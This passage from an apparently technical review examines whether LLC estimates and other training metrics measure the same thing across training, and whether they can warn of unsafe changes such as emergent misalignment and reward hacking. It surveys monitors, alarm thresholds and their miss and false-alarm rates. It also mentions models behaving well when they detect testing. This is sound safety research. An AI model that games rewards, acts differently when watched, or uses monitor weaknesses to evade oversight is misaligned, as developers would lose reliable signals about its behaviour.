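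The shared sequence does not show that the models use the same mechanisms, or that their LLC estimates would agree at matching points. Michaelov and colleagues measured only behaviour, and in the one- and two-layer language models the same behavioural change fell at different places on the LLC curve. Some of the agreement is unsurprising, since any competent model will give common words higher probabilities than rare ones. A correlation of 0.93 leaves about 14 percent of the variation unshared, enough for a rare but dangerous behaviour to develop in one model and not another.

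The direct comparison of architectures used models with 130 to 169 million weights and covered only the first 4,000 training steps, while the evidence on larger scales comes from transformers alone. This evidence therefore doesn't establish that a large Mamba model and a large transformer continue to develop in parallel late in training.

### When the objective changes

Pretraining teaches a language model to predict text, but developers often train it further with rewards for good answers. An LLC defined on the prediction loss does not describe the new objective. If researchers switch to a coefficient based on reward, the measured value can jump even though no weight has changed.

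*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* defines such a coefficient by replacing the loss in the volume law with regret, the agent's shortfall from the best possible average reward. The researchers prove a version of the free-energy formula for this coefficient under certain conditions, including that the network can represent an optimal policy exactly. A network with a softmax output gives every action a nonzero probability, so in practice it can only approach such a policy.

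In their experiment, a mouse has to find cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The reward is 1 for reaching the cheese, discounted for every extra step. In some episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner, and in the rest it can be anywhere. The mouse typically goes through three phases during training. It first moves up or left at random, then heads for the corner but takes the cheese if it lies on the way, and finally goes straight to the cheese.

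| Phase | Average LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| To the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| Straight to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

These numbers can't be compared with a language model's estimates. Doubling every reward would leave the exact coefficient unchanged, but it would change the estimate unless the researchers also halved the inverse temperature. Regret also has a maximum, unlike the usual loss for language models. With an inverse temperature of 1,000, the average estimate in the last phase means that the sampler's disturbances reduced the mouse's reward by about 0.33, when a perfect policy earns less than 1. Once a disturbed policy is hardly better than a random one, further damage barely raises the regret, and so barely raises the estimate.

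Even with one objective, the estimate depends on more than behaviour, since it gradually fell during the last phase of every run although the policy hardly changed. The same training step can also fall in different phases in different runs. The researchers' fitted formula puts the move from the first phase to the second at about 670 steps when the discount factor is 0.97 and about 1,670 when it is 0.99, if the cheese has an even chance of being placed at random. Some other combinations of settings skip the second phase entirely, so that phase cannot be aligned across all runs.

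The researchers propose comparing agents trained with different discount factors or cheese placements by estimating all their coefficients on one fixed regret function. This works in principle because the same policies are optimal in every such setting, except at the extremes. They also tried an extreme case, computing the estimate as if the cheese were always in the corner. The last two phases then both have zero regret, since heading for the corner always finds the cheese. The estimate often still showed a spike or a change of slope at the transition between these phases, but it varied much more within each phase and between seeds. Using the same regret function for all models therefore removes one difference between them but may make the estimates noisier.

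For a language model, the original prediction loss could serve as a fixed basis for comparing LLC estimates. But once training with rewards begins, the weights may no longer be near a minimum of that loss, and its slope can distort the estimates. The KL divergence that Ji and colleagues used avoids this problem and can be applied both before and after the objective changes if the prompts stay the same, but it measures a different quantity from the LLC.

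## How could invariance be tested for these metrics?

A literature search found no published invariance test of the LLC estimate or of any metric derived from it. In the nearest work, Sühr and colleagues recommend confirmatory factor analysis, the standard statistical test of invariance, for comparing language models' answers with people's. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports invariance across five checkpoints of a language model trained by reinforcement learning, but uses the word to mean that a probe of the model's internal activations detected errors about equally well at each one. A score can stay constant without being invariant in Meredith's sense, because a change in the loading may have hidden a change in the construct.

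### The textbook design

In a factor analysis of training metrics, runs would take the place of people. A researcher would train many networks that differ only in their seeds, pick a few points in training as the occasions, and compute at least three indicators at each. These might be an LLC estimate, the coarsest rounding of the weights that the network tolerates, and the Fisher trace. For seed i, indicator j and occasion t, the model is

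score_ijt = a_jt + b_jt × C_it + e_ijt.

The construct C has no natural unit, so the researcher gives it the scale of one indicator by fixing that indicator's loading at 1 and its intercept at 0 on every occasion. The configural model leaves the other loadings and intercepts free. The researcher then constrains the loadings to be equal across occasions, and then the intercepts as well.

Researchers usually judge the loss of fit at each step with the comparative fit index (CFI). It equals 1 minus the ratio of the model's misfit to that of a baseline model with uncorrelated indicators, where misfit is the chi-squared statistic minus the degrees of freedom. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges for promoting daily water and energy conservation* (2025), a behavioural study, applies a common rule that accepts a level of invariance if the CFI and two other fit indices, RMSEA and SRMR,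 each change by at most 0.01.

Methodologists chose such cut-offs largely by simulating questionnaire-like data with samples in the hundreds, so the cut-offs may not suit training metrics. Suppose requiring equal loadings raises the misfit from 20 to 35. If the baseline misfit is 1,000, the CFI falls from 0.980 to 0.965 and the model fails. If the indicators are more strongly correlated and the baseline misfit is 3,000, the CFI falls only from 0.993 to 0.988 and the model passes. Indicators computed from the same weights may correlate very strongly, which would make the rule too lenient.

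### Why a few runs are not enough

With one number per checkpoint, the model has no unique solution. The data give an average and a variance over seeds at each checkpoint, but the model has five unknowns there: the intercept, the loading, the error variance, and the construct's own average and variance. Correlations between checkpoints don't help, because the construct's own correlations over time are also unknown.

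Three indicators at three checkpoints give nine numbers per run, which have 54 means, variances and covariances in total. A typical configural model has 39 unknowns, so these provide enough information in principle to test it. But with only five runs, the covariance matrix of the nine numbers is always singular, so standard fitting methods can't invert it. Inverting it requires at least ten runs, and stable estimates usually require hundreds.

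Hundreds of runs are feasible for very small networks. Cullen and colleagues tracked two indicators in 100 networks that learned modular addition, and Lakkapragada trained 500 networks on a similar task. A study of this kind with a third indicator could attempt the textbook test, but the test might still fail because the runs are too alike. The factor model estimates the loadings from differences between runs, and if all the networks have nearly the same amount of structure at step 10,000, the remaining differences are mostly noise. Varying the data or the weight decay would make the runs differ more, but it could also change the loadings.

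More checkpoints from one run can't replace more runs. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) used ten checkpoints from one run to test a score for how strongly a language model in training reacts to small disturbances. The score correlated at 0.640 with how far disturbed copies of the model drifted apart, while the learning rate alone correlated with that drift at 0.984. Neighbouring checkpoints share a history, and any metric that follows the learning-rate schedule can look informative within one run.

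The indicators also need separate sources of error. Cai's five readings, for example, all come from the same chains. If a chain drifts to lower loss, the resulting error affects all five readings, and a factor model will treat that shared error as part of the construct.

Results also depend on how the researcher aligns checkpoints across runs. Suppose the estimate rises by 2 points per thousand steps, and one run reaches each stage of learning 3,000 steps later than another. At the same step, their estimates will differ by 6 points even if the metric is perfectly invariant by stage. Aligning the runs at plateaus of the LLC curve would be circular, because the LLC is one of the metrics being tested. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) chose checkpoints of small transformers from a grid of weight size and training loss, using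 a rule fixed before the main runs began. The results therefore could not influence the choice, though checkpoints in the same cell can still differ in other respects.

Even a thousand well-aligned runs would not reveal drift that all the indicators share, because the construct's unit comes from one of them. To detect shared drift, researchers need something whose true value they know independently of the indicators.

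### Reference networks as anchors

In deep linear networks, the true LLC is known. A researcher could construct two sets of minima, each with LLCs of, say, 20, 40, 60 and 80, and give one set low curvature, as early in training, and the other high curvature, as late in training. The true LLC takes the place of C, so no factor model is needed. The researcher would then fit a straight line of estimated LLC against true LLC in each set and compare the slopes and intercepts.

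In a hypothetical example, minima with LLCs of 20 and 60 give estimates of 12 and 32 in the low-curvature set, and 20 and 58 in the high-curvature set. The slopes of the estimate against the LLC are then 0.5 and 0.95. A 10-point rise in the estimate would mean a rise of 20 in the LLC in the first set but about 10.5 in the second. Metric invariance would fail, and the slopes would show by how much.

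Hitchcock and Hoogland provide most of the tools. In their benchmark, they found different biases at more and less degenerate minima. For every sampler except SGHMC, the best step size was the same at both, so separate tuning doesn't explain the difference. In an invariance test, the researcher should fix the settings without looking at the true LLCs, because the true LLC is unknown in a real training run.

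They also describe a symmetry that allows a particularly clean test. Inserting an invertible matrix and its inverse between two layers of a deep linear network changes the curvature in weight space but leaves the network's function and LLC exactly the same. This is Meredith's condition almost literally, since the distribution of scores should not change when the construct stays fixed and something else varies.

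The same operation works in a transformer, where each attention head multiplies its value and output matrices together. A researcher could apply it to a language model's existing checkpoints without retraining. If a mild change of this kind moved the estimate by 30 points, a 30-point rise between two checkpoints could occur without new structure.

Reference networks have limits as anchors. All the benchmark's points are exact minima, so it can't be used to test the effect of a slope. Hitchcock and Hoogland also warn against extrapolating from deep linear networks, because these don't show every form of degeneracy. In these networks, the LLC is always half the codimension of the solution set (the number of dimensions the set lacks). In other models it can be lower, for example when the loss has quartic directions, which a strongly localised estimator almost entirely misses. Simple losses with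 known LLCs could fill part of this gap.

They can also show where an error comes from. The loss u²v² has an LLC of 0.5. Cai calculated that a perfect sampler at the chosen temperature and radius would return 0.425 from the variance of the loss. The actual sampler averaged 0.431 over five trials (standard deviation 0.096). Most of the shortfall came from the finite scale, so longer chains would not correct it.

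### Planting changes of known size

Anchors test whether the estimate follows the LLC. A researcher can test whether it follows structure by adding a known amount of structure at different points in training.

A weak version of this test adds new weights to the network, each with its own quadratic penalty in the loss. A hundred of them raise the LLC by 50 at any checkpoint. Because they don't interact with the existing weights, they would also raise a perfect sampler's estimate by a constant amount across checkpoints, about 45 with the language model's settings and a curvature of 46. This checks the sampler but doesn't test whether the network's own structure counts equally at each stage.

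A better test would teach the network a known amount of information. If it memorises 100 arbitrary pairs of tokens, with each answer drawn at random from a vocabulary of 5,000, it has stored about 1,230 bits. The researcher could add 100, 200 and 400 pairs to copies of an early and a late checkpoint and compare how much each addition raises the estimate. A control copy should train for the same number of steps on pairs that follow a rule the network already knows, so that the extra training can't account for the difference.

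Truong's experiment is a good template for the control. Two branches continued from each checkpoint, using the same batches and random numbers. The only difference was that one branch had three times the usual weight decay for 200 steps, so any difference in test loss came from that change.

Truong also planted a signal in the data analysis to find out how strong an effect had to be for the method to detect it. The method became reliable at a strength of 0.710, but the corresponding component in the real data measured 0.092. The negative result therefore rules out strong signals of that kind but not weak ones. An invariance study that finds no difference between early and late loadings should report the smallest difference it could have detected.

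### Separating the sources of variation

A variance-components study estimates how much of the variation in a metric comes from each part of the procedure. It needs several seeds, several checkpoints per seed, several sampler chains per checkpoint, and several settings.

In an invented example with five seeds, five chains per checkpoint and one sampler setting, the average estimate rises by 20 between two checkpoints. The example assumes that an earlier study found the variances in the second column. The last column shows how much each source contributes to the variance of the average rise.

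| Source of variation | Variance | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed, same at both checkpoints | 400 | Cancels | 0 |
| Seed, different at each checkpoint | 4 | 2 × 4 / 5 | 1.6 |
| Chain | 16 | 2 × 16 / 25 | 1.3 |
| Setting, same at both checkpoints | 900 | Cancels | 0 |
| Setting, different at each checkpoint | 100 | 2 × 100 / 1 | 200 |

Ignoring the settings, the standard error of the rise is √2.9, or 1.7, and a rise of 20 looks beyond doubt. Including them makes it about 14.2, so another reasonable setting might have shown hardly any rise. Training 100 seeds would reduce it only to 14.1, but running four settings on the original five seeds would halve it to about 7.2. (This treats the settings as a random sample of the reasonable ones, which is a simplification.)

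Truong measured variance components for a different quantity, the response to the weight-decay pulse. The study used 114 checkpoints from ten new pairs of runs, with three continuations from each checkpoint. The two runs in a pair shared a seed and differed in weight decay, so Truong counted each pair as one independent unit. After 500 steps, the variance was 0.133 between checkpoints and 0.009 between continuations of the same checkpoint, so checkpoints accounted for 93 percent of the total. After 2,000 steps, their share had fallen to 53 percent because random differences between continuations had accumulated.

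A reliable measurement of this kind can still fail to transfer between runs. Truong computed 15 descriptors of each checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients. Within a run, they helped predict how a checkpoint would respond. But when Truong used them to find checkpoints in other runs that would respond alike, the apparent improvement of 16 percent was no better than chance. Improvements at least as large appeared in 30 of 100 placebo analyses, which shuffled the relevant part of the descriptors between runs.

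Cai's study of five networks used five chains per checkpoint and four radii, a design that can separate the sources of variation in an LLC-type metric. The published figures average over the chains, so they don't separate chain noise from differences between seeds. They do show that, at epoch 40, the choice of radius changed the corrected variance thirteenfold, while the standard deviation between seeds was 2 to 6 percent.

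### Repeating the analysis at every defensible setting

A large effect of the settings would be harmless if each setting only changed the unit and the zero point. Cai's averages allow a rough test of this. Suppose the reading at each radius is a + bC, where a and b are fixed for that radius. The early fall divided by the late rise should then be the same at every radius, because subtracting readings removes a and dividing the differences removes b.

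| Radius multiplier | Fall, epochs 1 to 40 | Rise, epochs 40 to 100 | Fall divided by rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,105 | 5.5 | 201 |
| 1 | 1,205 | 48.3 | 25 |
| 2 | 1,022 | 101.1 | 10 |
| 4 | 406 | 53.4 | 8 |

The last ratio is very uncertain because the late rise varied greatly between seeds, but the first three differ by much more than the variation between seeds can explain. At most one of those three radii can have a fixed linear relation to any given construct. The average readings are in the same order, with epoch 1 highest and epoch 40 lowest, so they could all be increasing but curved functions of one construct. That would be enough to locate the turning point but not to compare the sizes of the fall and the rise.

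Cai kept the step size fixed, so changing the radius also changed the sampler's numerical accuracy, and the two effects can't be separated in the table. A fuller study would vary the radius, step size, temperature, method of aligning runs and amount of smoothing, and report the result for every combination. The researcher has to decide beforehand which settings are defensible, and testing them on problems with known answers can help. On the loss u²v², for example, Cai's corrected variance averaged about 4.1 with the smallest step size tested and 9.4 with the largest, when the exact value was about 0.42. Including settings this inaccurate would exaggerate the disagreement.

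### The training-predictability study

*Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) is an example of this kind of care. It examines how well a network's recent weight changes predict its next ones, in image classifiers and in Pythia language models. The study doesn't test invariance or use the LLC, but it deals with many of the same problems.

Wang, Tang and Qi used three families of probes. The first checks whether weights keep moving in the same direction, the second measures how much of the next movement lies outside the space spanned by the last five updates, and the third fits a small predictive model. The families mostly agreed, but Wang, Tang and Qi point out that all the probes use the same stored weights. They therefore treat even a correlation of 0.978 with another summary of the same trajectory as a sign of consistency rather than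 independent confirmation.

Wang, Tang and Qi also worked out what each probe would show by chance. For a group of D weights moving in a random direction, the share of the movement's length outside a five-dimensional space is about √((D − 5)/D). That is 0.83 for 16 weights but 0.9999 for 32,768, so a fixed threshold of 0.7 means different things for small and large groups. In the classifiers, about 31 percent of the small groups of ordinary weights passed the threshold, and chance accounted for about 25 of those percentage points. To correct for this, they shuffled which weights belonged together and used the shuffled groups as the baseline.

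The correction created a new problem, which they caught. In Pythia-70M, the number of unusually predictable groups in the attention weights dropped from 51 to 3 between steps 19,000 and 20,000, but the groups' median reading barely moved, from 0.9959 to 0.9952. The count dropped because the threshold from the shuffled groups had fallen from 0.994 to 0.720. A plot of only the calibrated count would have shown a sudden change in the groups' predictability that hadn't happened.

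A quadratic landscape matched to each checkpoint's slope and curvature could provide an equivalent standard for the LLC. If the sampler produced the same rise in the LLC estimate there, the rise would not be evidence of anything beyond slope and curvature. The researcher would need to plot the estimate and the standard separately, for the reason Pythia-70M illustrates.

Comparing Pythia models of different sizes at the same training step also matches them on amount of data, because they all trained on the same number of tokens per step. Wang, Tang and Qi state that it doesn't match the models on loss, computation or progress in learning. They exclude the 1-billion-weight model because it trained with a different number format, has fewer layers than the next smaller model, and has a faulty published checkpoint.

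They also state which measure each claim about model size relies on. Predictable structure appeared later in larger models by one measure, but a collapse in the calibrated signal, dated by another measure, came earlier in the 410-million-weight model than in the 160-million-weight one. The two smaller models in their main comparison showed a late change near the point where their loss was lowest. The 410-million-weight model showed a similar change with no such low point, so a rule linking the two, learned from the smaller models, would have failed at the next size up.

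### Deciding in advance what would count

Any of these tests will show some difference between early and late training, so the researcher first needs to set a tolerance, which should be based on the intended use. If a team could accept a 10 percent error when comparing an early rise with a late one, the loadings must differ by no more than 10 percent.

| Test | Counts for invariance | Counts against |
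|---|---|---|
| Reference networks | Slopes and intercepts agree within the tolerance at low and high curvature | Either differs by more than the tolerance |
| Function-preserving changes to the weights | The estimate stays within the tolerance | It moves by as much as the rises under study |
| Memorised pairs | The same number of pairs adds the same amount early and late, and the control adds little | The amounts differ, or the control adds as much |
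| Factor model of many small networks | Equal loadings and intercepts fit about as well as free ones | The fit clearly worsens |
| Range of settings | The ratio of two changes is the same at every setting | The ratio depends on the setting |

Failing to find a difference between early and late loadings is not enough to show invariance. Suppose that each memorised pair adds 2.0 points early in training and 2.6 points late, and that the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from −1.0 to 2.2. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the late loading could be anywhere from half to about double the early one. The result would support invariance only if the whole interval lay within the tolerance, here −0.2 to 0.2, and would count against it only if the whole interval lay outside. An interval that lies partly inside the tolerance is inconclusive, and this is the most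 likely outcome with five runs.

The final test should also use new runs. Truong developed the method on five pairs of runs, then kept it unchanged and trained ten more pairs to measure how reproducible the response was. The later analyses of descriptors reused the first five pairs, and Truong labels these analyses as development results.

The tests can give different results because each checks the estimate against a different construct. An estimate that passes the test with reference networks but fails the one with memorised pairs may track the LLC consistently without tracking stored information consistently. A researcher could then use it to study geometry, but not to compare how much a network learned in two periods.

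## Can these metrics give early warning of unsafe changes?

Early warning is the most demanding use safety researchers propose for these metrics, because a team has to act on individual readings during training. Early warning requires a clearly defined event, enough lead time, known rates of misses and false alarms, a threshold set in advance, and costs the team can afford.

The event being predicted needs to be specific enough that a team can check whether it happened without using the metric under test, such as "more than 6 percent of the model's answers to these questions are harmful." "Harmful structure forms" is too vague, because nobody could say afterwards whether it had happened.

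Lead time is the interval between the warning and the event. Suppose a team saves a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, computing the metric takes as long as 500 training steps, and investigating an alarm takes as long as 2,000. If a change begins just after a checkpoint, the team may not respond for 3,500 steps, so a lead of 3,000 steps could be too short.

### Why most alarms may be false

Suppose a training run is divided into 1,000 windows, and a dangerous change occurs in 5 of them. A metric that detects 80 percent of dangerous changes and gives false alarms in 5 percent of ordinary windows would produce 4 true alarms and about 50 false ones, so only about 7 percent of its alarms would be true. For half of them to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.4 percent.

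Whether 50 false alarms are too many depends on how the team responds to an alarm. If each alarm only triggers a round of behavioural tests, the team runs about 54 rounds instead of 1,000 but misses one event in five. If each alarm halts a large training run, 50 false ones would probably lead the team to ignore the metric.

These rates are also hard to establish. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.4 percent, a team would need about 750 independent ordinary windows with no false alarms. Windows from the same run share a history, so they are not independent and the team would need more of them. Dangerous events are rarer than ordinary windows, and detecting 4 out of 5 is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from 28 to 99 percent.

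*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a procedure for monitoring training. Developers decide in advance what range is acceptable for a metric and how they will intervene if it leaves that range. After intervening, they check that the problem does not return. No published system does all of this at scale.

### The case for watching the geometry

Proponents argue that behavioural tests may detect unsafe changes too late or miss them. An ability can appear after a little extra training, so a good result at one checkpoint is only limited evidence that the next is safe. Developers can test only for harms they have thought of, and a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested. If the internal structure behind a behaviour forms before the behaviour appears, measuring the network's internals could give earlier warning.

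Internal structure sometimes forms before behavior improves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes language models trained to fill in missing words, in which attention heads began to follow grammatical structure before scores on a grammar benchmark improved. Suppressing this structure delayed the improvement, which suggests that the structure helped cause it. In other models, circuits for recalling facts formed during a plateau in factual knowledge, before it improved rapidly. In grokking, the circuit for the general rule grows gradually while accuracy on new examples stays near chance.

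The researchers who found these precursors knew what to look for. To track the grokking circuit, for example, they first had to reverse-engineer the finished network. A team worried about an unknown mechanism can't do that in advance. The LLC is attractive because it needs no description of the mechanism. The refined LLC curves of Wang and colleagues helped them find a multigram circuit that nobody had documented. Proponents hope that geometry could likewise show that something has changed, without a separate test for each harm, and that slower methods could then identify the change.

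### Do LLC curves lead or accompany change?

Hoogland and colleagues claim only that changes in the LLC estimate coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, and they call this suggestive evidence. They identified stage boundaries after training by smoothing the whole LLC curve. Identifying a plateau this way requires estimates from both sides of it, but during a run a team has only the earlier ones.

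The estimator may also respond late to a developing circuit. If a half-built circuit doesn't yet affect the network's predictions, disturbing its weights hardly changes the loss, so the circuit adds little to the estimate. The estimate could still rise before a benchmark score does, because the loss reflects small improvements that a pass-or-fail test misses. But then tracking the probability of the relevant answer might give the same warning with less computation.

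Rare behaviour is even harder to detect. Suppose a harmful behaviour affects one token in 100,000, and disturbing its circuit raises the loss on those tokens by 5 nats. The average loss then rises by 0.00005 nats, which adds about 0.001 to the LLC estimate at the two-layer language model's settings. A data-refined LLC computed on the affected tokens would show the circuit clearly, but the team would have to know which tokens to use, so the metric loses much of its advantage over targeted tests for rare harms.

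No published study seems to have tested an LLC-type metric on a safety-relevant change in a large model. The nearest evidence may come from Scherlis and Belrose, who compared the local volumes of a poisoned image classifier and a normal one and found that the difference reversed during training.

Another obstacle is the compute needed to estimate the LLC. One LLC curve for a small model took about 200 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single graphics processor). For the two-layer language model, for example, running ten chains of 200 steps at each of 100 checkpoints would require 200,000 gradient steps, four times as many as the training run itself. Measuring fewer checkpoints would take less compute, but the wider gaps between measurements would shorten the lead time. Refined LLCs need separate chains for each component or dataset, and according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers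 have so far demonstrated them only on toy models.

### Critical slowing down

Ecologists have also looked for warning signs that don't depend on knowing the mechanism. In *Early-Warning Signals for Critical Transitions* (2009), Scheffer and colleagues argued that lakes, climates and many other systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a tipping point. This is called critical slowing down. In a simple model, the state x follows

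xₜ₊₁ = αxₜ + noise,

where α is the share of a disturbance that remains after one time step. If the noise has variance σ², then x has variance σ²/(1 − α²). As α rises from 0.5 to 0.95, the variance grows nearly eightfold and successive readings become more alike. An observer can look for both signs without understanding the system.

A network could also show critical slowing down if a direction in weight space flattened before a transition. With the sampler settings used for the language model, if the curvature fell from 46 to 0, the variance of the sampler's movement along that direction would grow about elevenfold. But the LLC estimate depends on the loss, which rises less for the same movement as the direction flattens, so the direction's contribution to the estimate would fall from 0.45 to 0. Noise would probably hide a change this small, since repeated estimates for the regression transformer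 had an average standard deviation of 4.2. Recording how much the weights vary would be a better way to look for critical slowing down.

The theory also may not apply to training. It describes a system that stays near an equilibrium while conditions slowly change, but a network's weights may be moving steadily toward lower loss.

In *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), Boettiger and Hastings objected to how researchers had tested these signals. Many studies had looked for warnings in past data from systems already known to have collapsed. Boettiger and Hastings simulated systems that could collapse purely by chance, without approaching a tipping point, and selected the ones that collapsed. Common warning statistics gave false positives unusually often in this group. The prosecutor's fallacy here is to confuse the probability of a signal given a collapse with the probability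 of a collapse given a signal, which are 80 percent and 7 percent in the example of 1,000 windows.

Research on the LLC is open to the same objection, because many studies choose a network that goes through a known transition and then look for a change in the LLC curve. Boettiger and Hastings note that replicated experiments avoid this problem. For training metrics, those experiments would have to include runs without a transition. In the toy-model test that varied sparsity, the LLC estimate drifted most where no transition occurred.

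### Signals that move before behaviour

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, proposes a signal based on a network's internal activity instead of its weights. The method tries to sort the activity into clusters. A number β, which the method learns as it goes, describes how tight the clusters are. Below a critical value, the best fit puts all the cluster centres in the same place. That value is

β_c = 1 / (largest variance of the activity in any direction).

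If the largest variance is 4, for example, β_c is 0.25. Once the ratio β/β_c exceeds 1, the merged arrangement becomes unstable and separate clusters can form. Yang treats this as the point where concepts can emerge.

Yang trained image networks without labels for 50 epochs, once normally and once with each of several changes to the procedure. One change removed sharpening, a step that helps stop the network from representing all images alike. Without sharpening, the ratio diverged from that of the normal run at epoch 2, and the accuracy of clusters based on the network's representations diverged at epoch 10. Final accuracy was about 25 percent, compared with 55 percent in the normal run.

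This is weak evidence that the ratio could serve as an alarm, as Yang partly acknowledges. Yang ran only one seed per condition and chose the thresholds for divergence after seeing the results. The ratio also diverged at epoch 2 when Yang used smaller batches, but that run ended with better accuracy, about 70 percent, so early divergence alone doesn't indicate whether the outcome will be good or bad. Yang also needed a normal run for comparison, which a developer who trains a frontier model only once would not have.

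The same signal gave much longer lead times in grokking, but it was less informative. In all 15 runs, the ratio passed 1 within the first 60 steps. Networks with the standard weight decay generalised after about 8,900 steps. In networks with no weight decay, the ratio passed 1 at about the same time and reached its highest values, but these networks did not generalise within 50,000 steps. They might have done so later, since networks with a weight decay of 0.1 took about 147,000 steps. Yang gives a formula that estimates the delay from the weight decay, but fitted it to the same set of runs.

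In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) found an even larger gap between internal signals and behaviour. Xun examined Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights at eight checkpoints each, using four kinds of question. To measure how well a signal separates two classes, Xun used AUROC, the probability that a random case from one class scores higher than a random case from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

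By step 1,000, a simple classifier could read the relevant information from the model's internal activity with an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size. The models' answers took far longer to reflect it. In the largest model, the answers' AUROC started at 0.524 and reached 0.909 only at the final checkpoint, step 143,000. In the 1-billion-weight model, it levelled off near 0.71. Xun also pushed the internal activity in the direction the classifier had found, but this had no detectable effect on the answers in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint.

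Xun concludes that such classifiers are well suited to early warning, though not to controlling a model. But an alarm based on this classifier would have gone off at the first checkpoint of every model, including the one whose answers never caught up, so it would not have predicted whether or when the behaviour would change. The strength of the internal signal may be more useful. It grew 38- to 57-fold in the three largest models but only threefold in the 1-billion-weight model, although four models are too few to establish a pattern. The whole study took about 480 GPU-hours, less than two and a half times as many as the small model's LLC curve.

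*Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a predictor of one safety-relevant event, reward hacking, in which a model earns high reward while its answers get worse for users. The predictor uses training diagnostics such as how much the model's behaviour has drifted and how varied its outputs are, and it has an AUROC of 0.82. If its scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both classes, a threshold with a 5 percent false alarm rate would detect only about 36 percent of reward hacking cases.

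### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a better test case because researchers can produce this safety problem on demand. In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues then reported that this change happened abruptly, at the same time as a sudden change in the direction of the weight updates. If this pattern were general, a team could tell when misalignment began from the weights alone.

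Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this pattern in a 14-billion-weight model fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They froze the original weights and trained a small set of added weights, called an adapter. At each checkpoint, they compared the adapter's movement over the previous five steps with its movement over the next five to see whether it had turned. The comparison showed a spike around step 200, but the spike did not match the rise in misaligned answers. They then alternated between training on good and bad advice. The direction kept oscillating whether the model was becoming more or less aligned, and the size of the gradient was no more reliable a sign. They tested only one model and mainly one dataset, so they can't rule out the pattern elsewhere, but their results show that it isn't universal.

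Rao and colleagues' behavioural results were also fragile. The model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good advice and then resist further bad advice, but this was largely because the good answers were longer. When they matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again. An alarm tuned to the first version of the experiment would have predicted an artefact of the data.

Developers can test behaviour at every checkpoint instead of relying on internal metrics. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, did this while fine-tuning 12 open models on insecure code. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds. Misalignment usually appeared late. At the last checkpoint before it appeared, the affected models had learned 93 percent of the coding task on average. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping before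 misalignment appeared would have preserved at least 90 percent of what the model learned of the task.

Any internal metric would find it hard to improve on these figures, since a team can often go back to the last checkpoint that passed. But the safe stopping point varied between seeds. One 235-billion-parameter model was still safe at step 24 with one seed but stayed safe only until step 12 with the other, so a stopping rule based on the first run would have stopped the second too late. Schreiber and Goldstein also counted a checkpoint as safe if it was not significantly worse than a model trained on secure code, so small changes could have begun earlier.

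*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) comes closer to showing that an internal signal can change before behaviour does. The researchers studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many features. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. They fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad data. The feature became substantially more active when only 5 percent of the data was bad, although these models scored 0 percent on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers did not appear until the share of bad data reached somewhere between 25 and 75 percent.

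The warning came at a lower proportion of bad data, not at an earlier point in training, because each mixture produced a separate model. Whether it counts as a success also depends on what the alarm is supposed to do. At 5 percent, it worked if its purpose is to detect bad training data, but it was a false alarm if its purpose is to predict that the model will fail the test. Some evidence supports the more favourable reading, since the feature was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding problems, which scored 0 percent on the main test but was more deceptive on others.

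### The nearest thing to a tested alarm

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) meets more of the requirements than any other work described here. Before fine-tuning, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues find directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. At each checkpoint, they run 115 neutral prompts through the model and measure how far its average activity has moved along each direction. A statistical model then predicts the rate of harmful answers, and an alarm goes off if the prediction exceeds 6 percent. They chose this threshold using four datasets and tested the alarm on three others.

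The test covered 468 checkpoints from models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The alarm missed 1.8 percent of the dangerous checkpoints and gave false alarms on 2.0 percent of the safe ones. Almost half of the checkpoints (217) were dangerous. If only 5 in 1,000 were dangerous, the same rates would give about 5 true alarms and 20 false ones. The alarm went off at or before the moment behaviour became dangerous in 20 of 24 dangerous runs, but "at or before" includes runs with no lead time.

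The study also shows that the size of the drift is not an invariant measure of misalignment. Two runs of one model had drifted by about the same overall amount, but one gave harmful answers 4 percent of the time and the other 29.2 percent. Nghiem and colleagues needed all seven traits to tell the two runs apart. When they trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the size of the drift levelled off within 10 steps, so it no longer showed how far misalignment had progressed. They warn that a change in the architecture, the training method, the length of training or the model's initial alignment may require recalibration.

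Calibration took 12 fine-tuning runs per model, including some designed to make the model misaligned. This is practical for fine-tuning, which takes fairly little compute to repeat. A developer can't do the same for a frontier model's pretraining, where researchers would most like to use the LLC.

### How drift affects each kind of alarm

An alarm can respond to a metric's level, its rate of change or a turning point, and each needs a different degree of invariance. An alarm set at a fixed level is the most vulnerable. Suppose the readings in the base-rate example are normally distributed, and their average shifts after the team sets the alarm's threshold.

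| Shift in all readings | Events detected out of 5 | False alarms in 995 windows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 50 |
| Up by one standard deviation | 4.8 | 258 |
| Down by one standard deviation | 2.2 | 4 |

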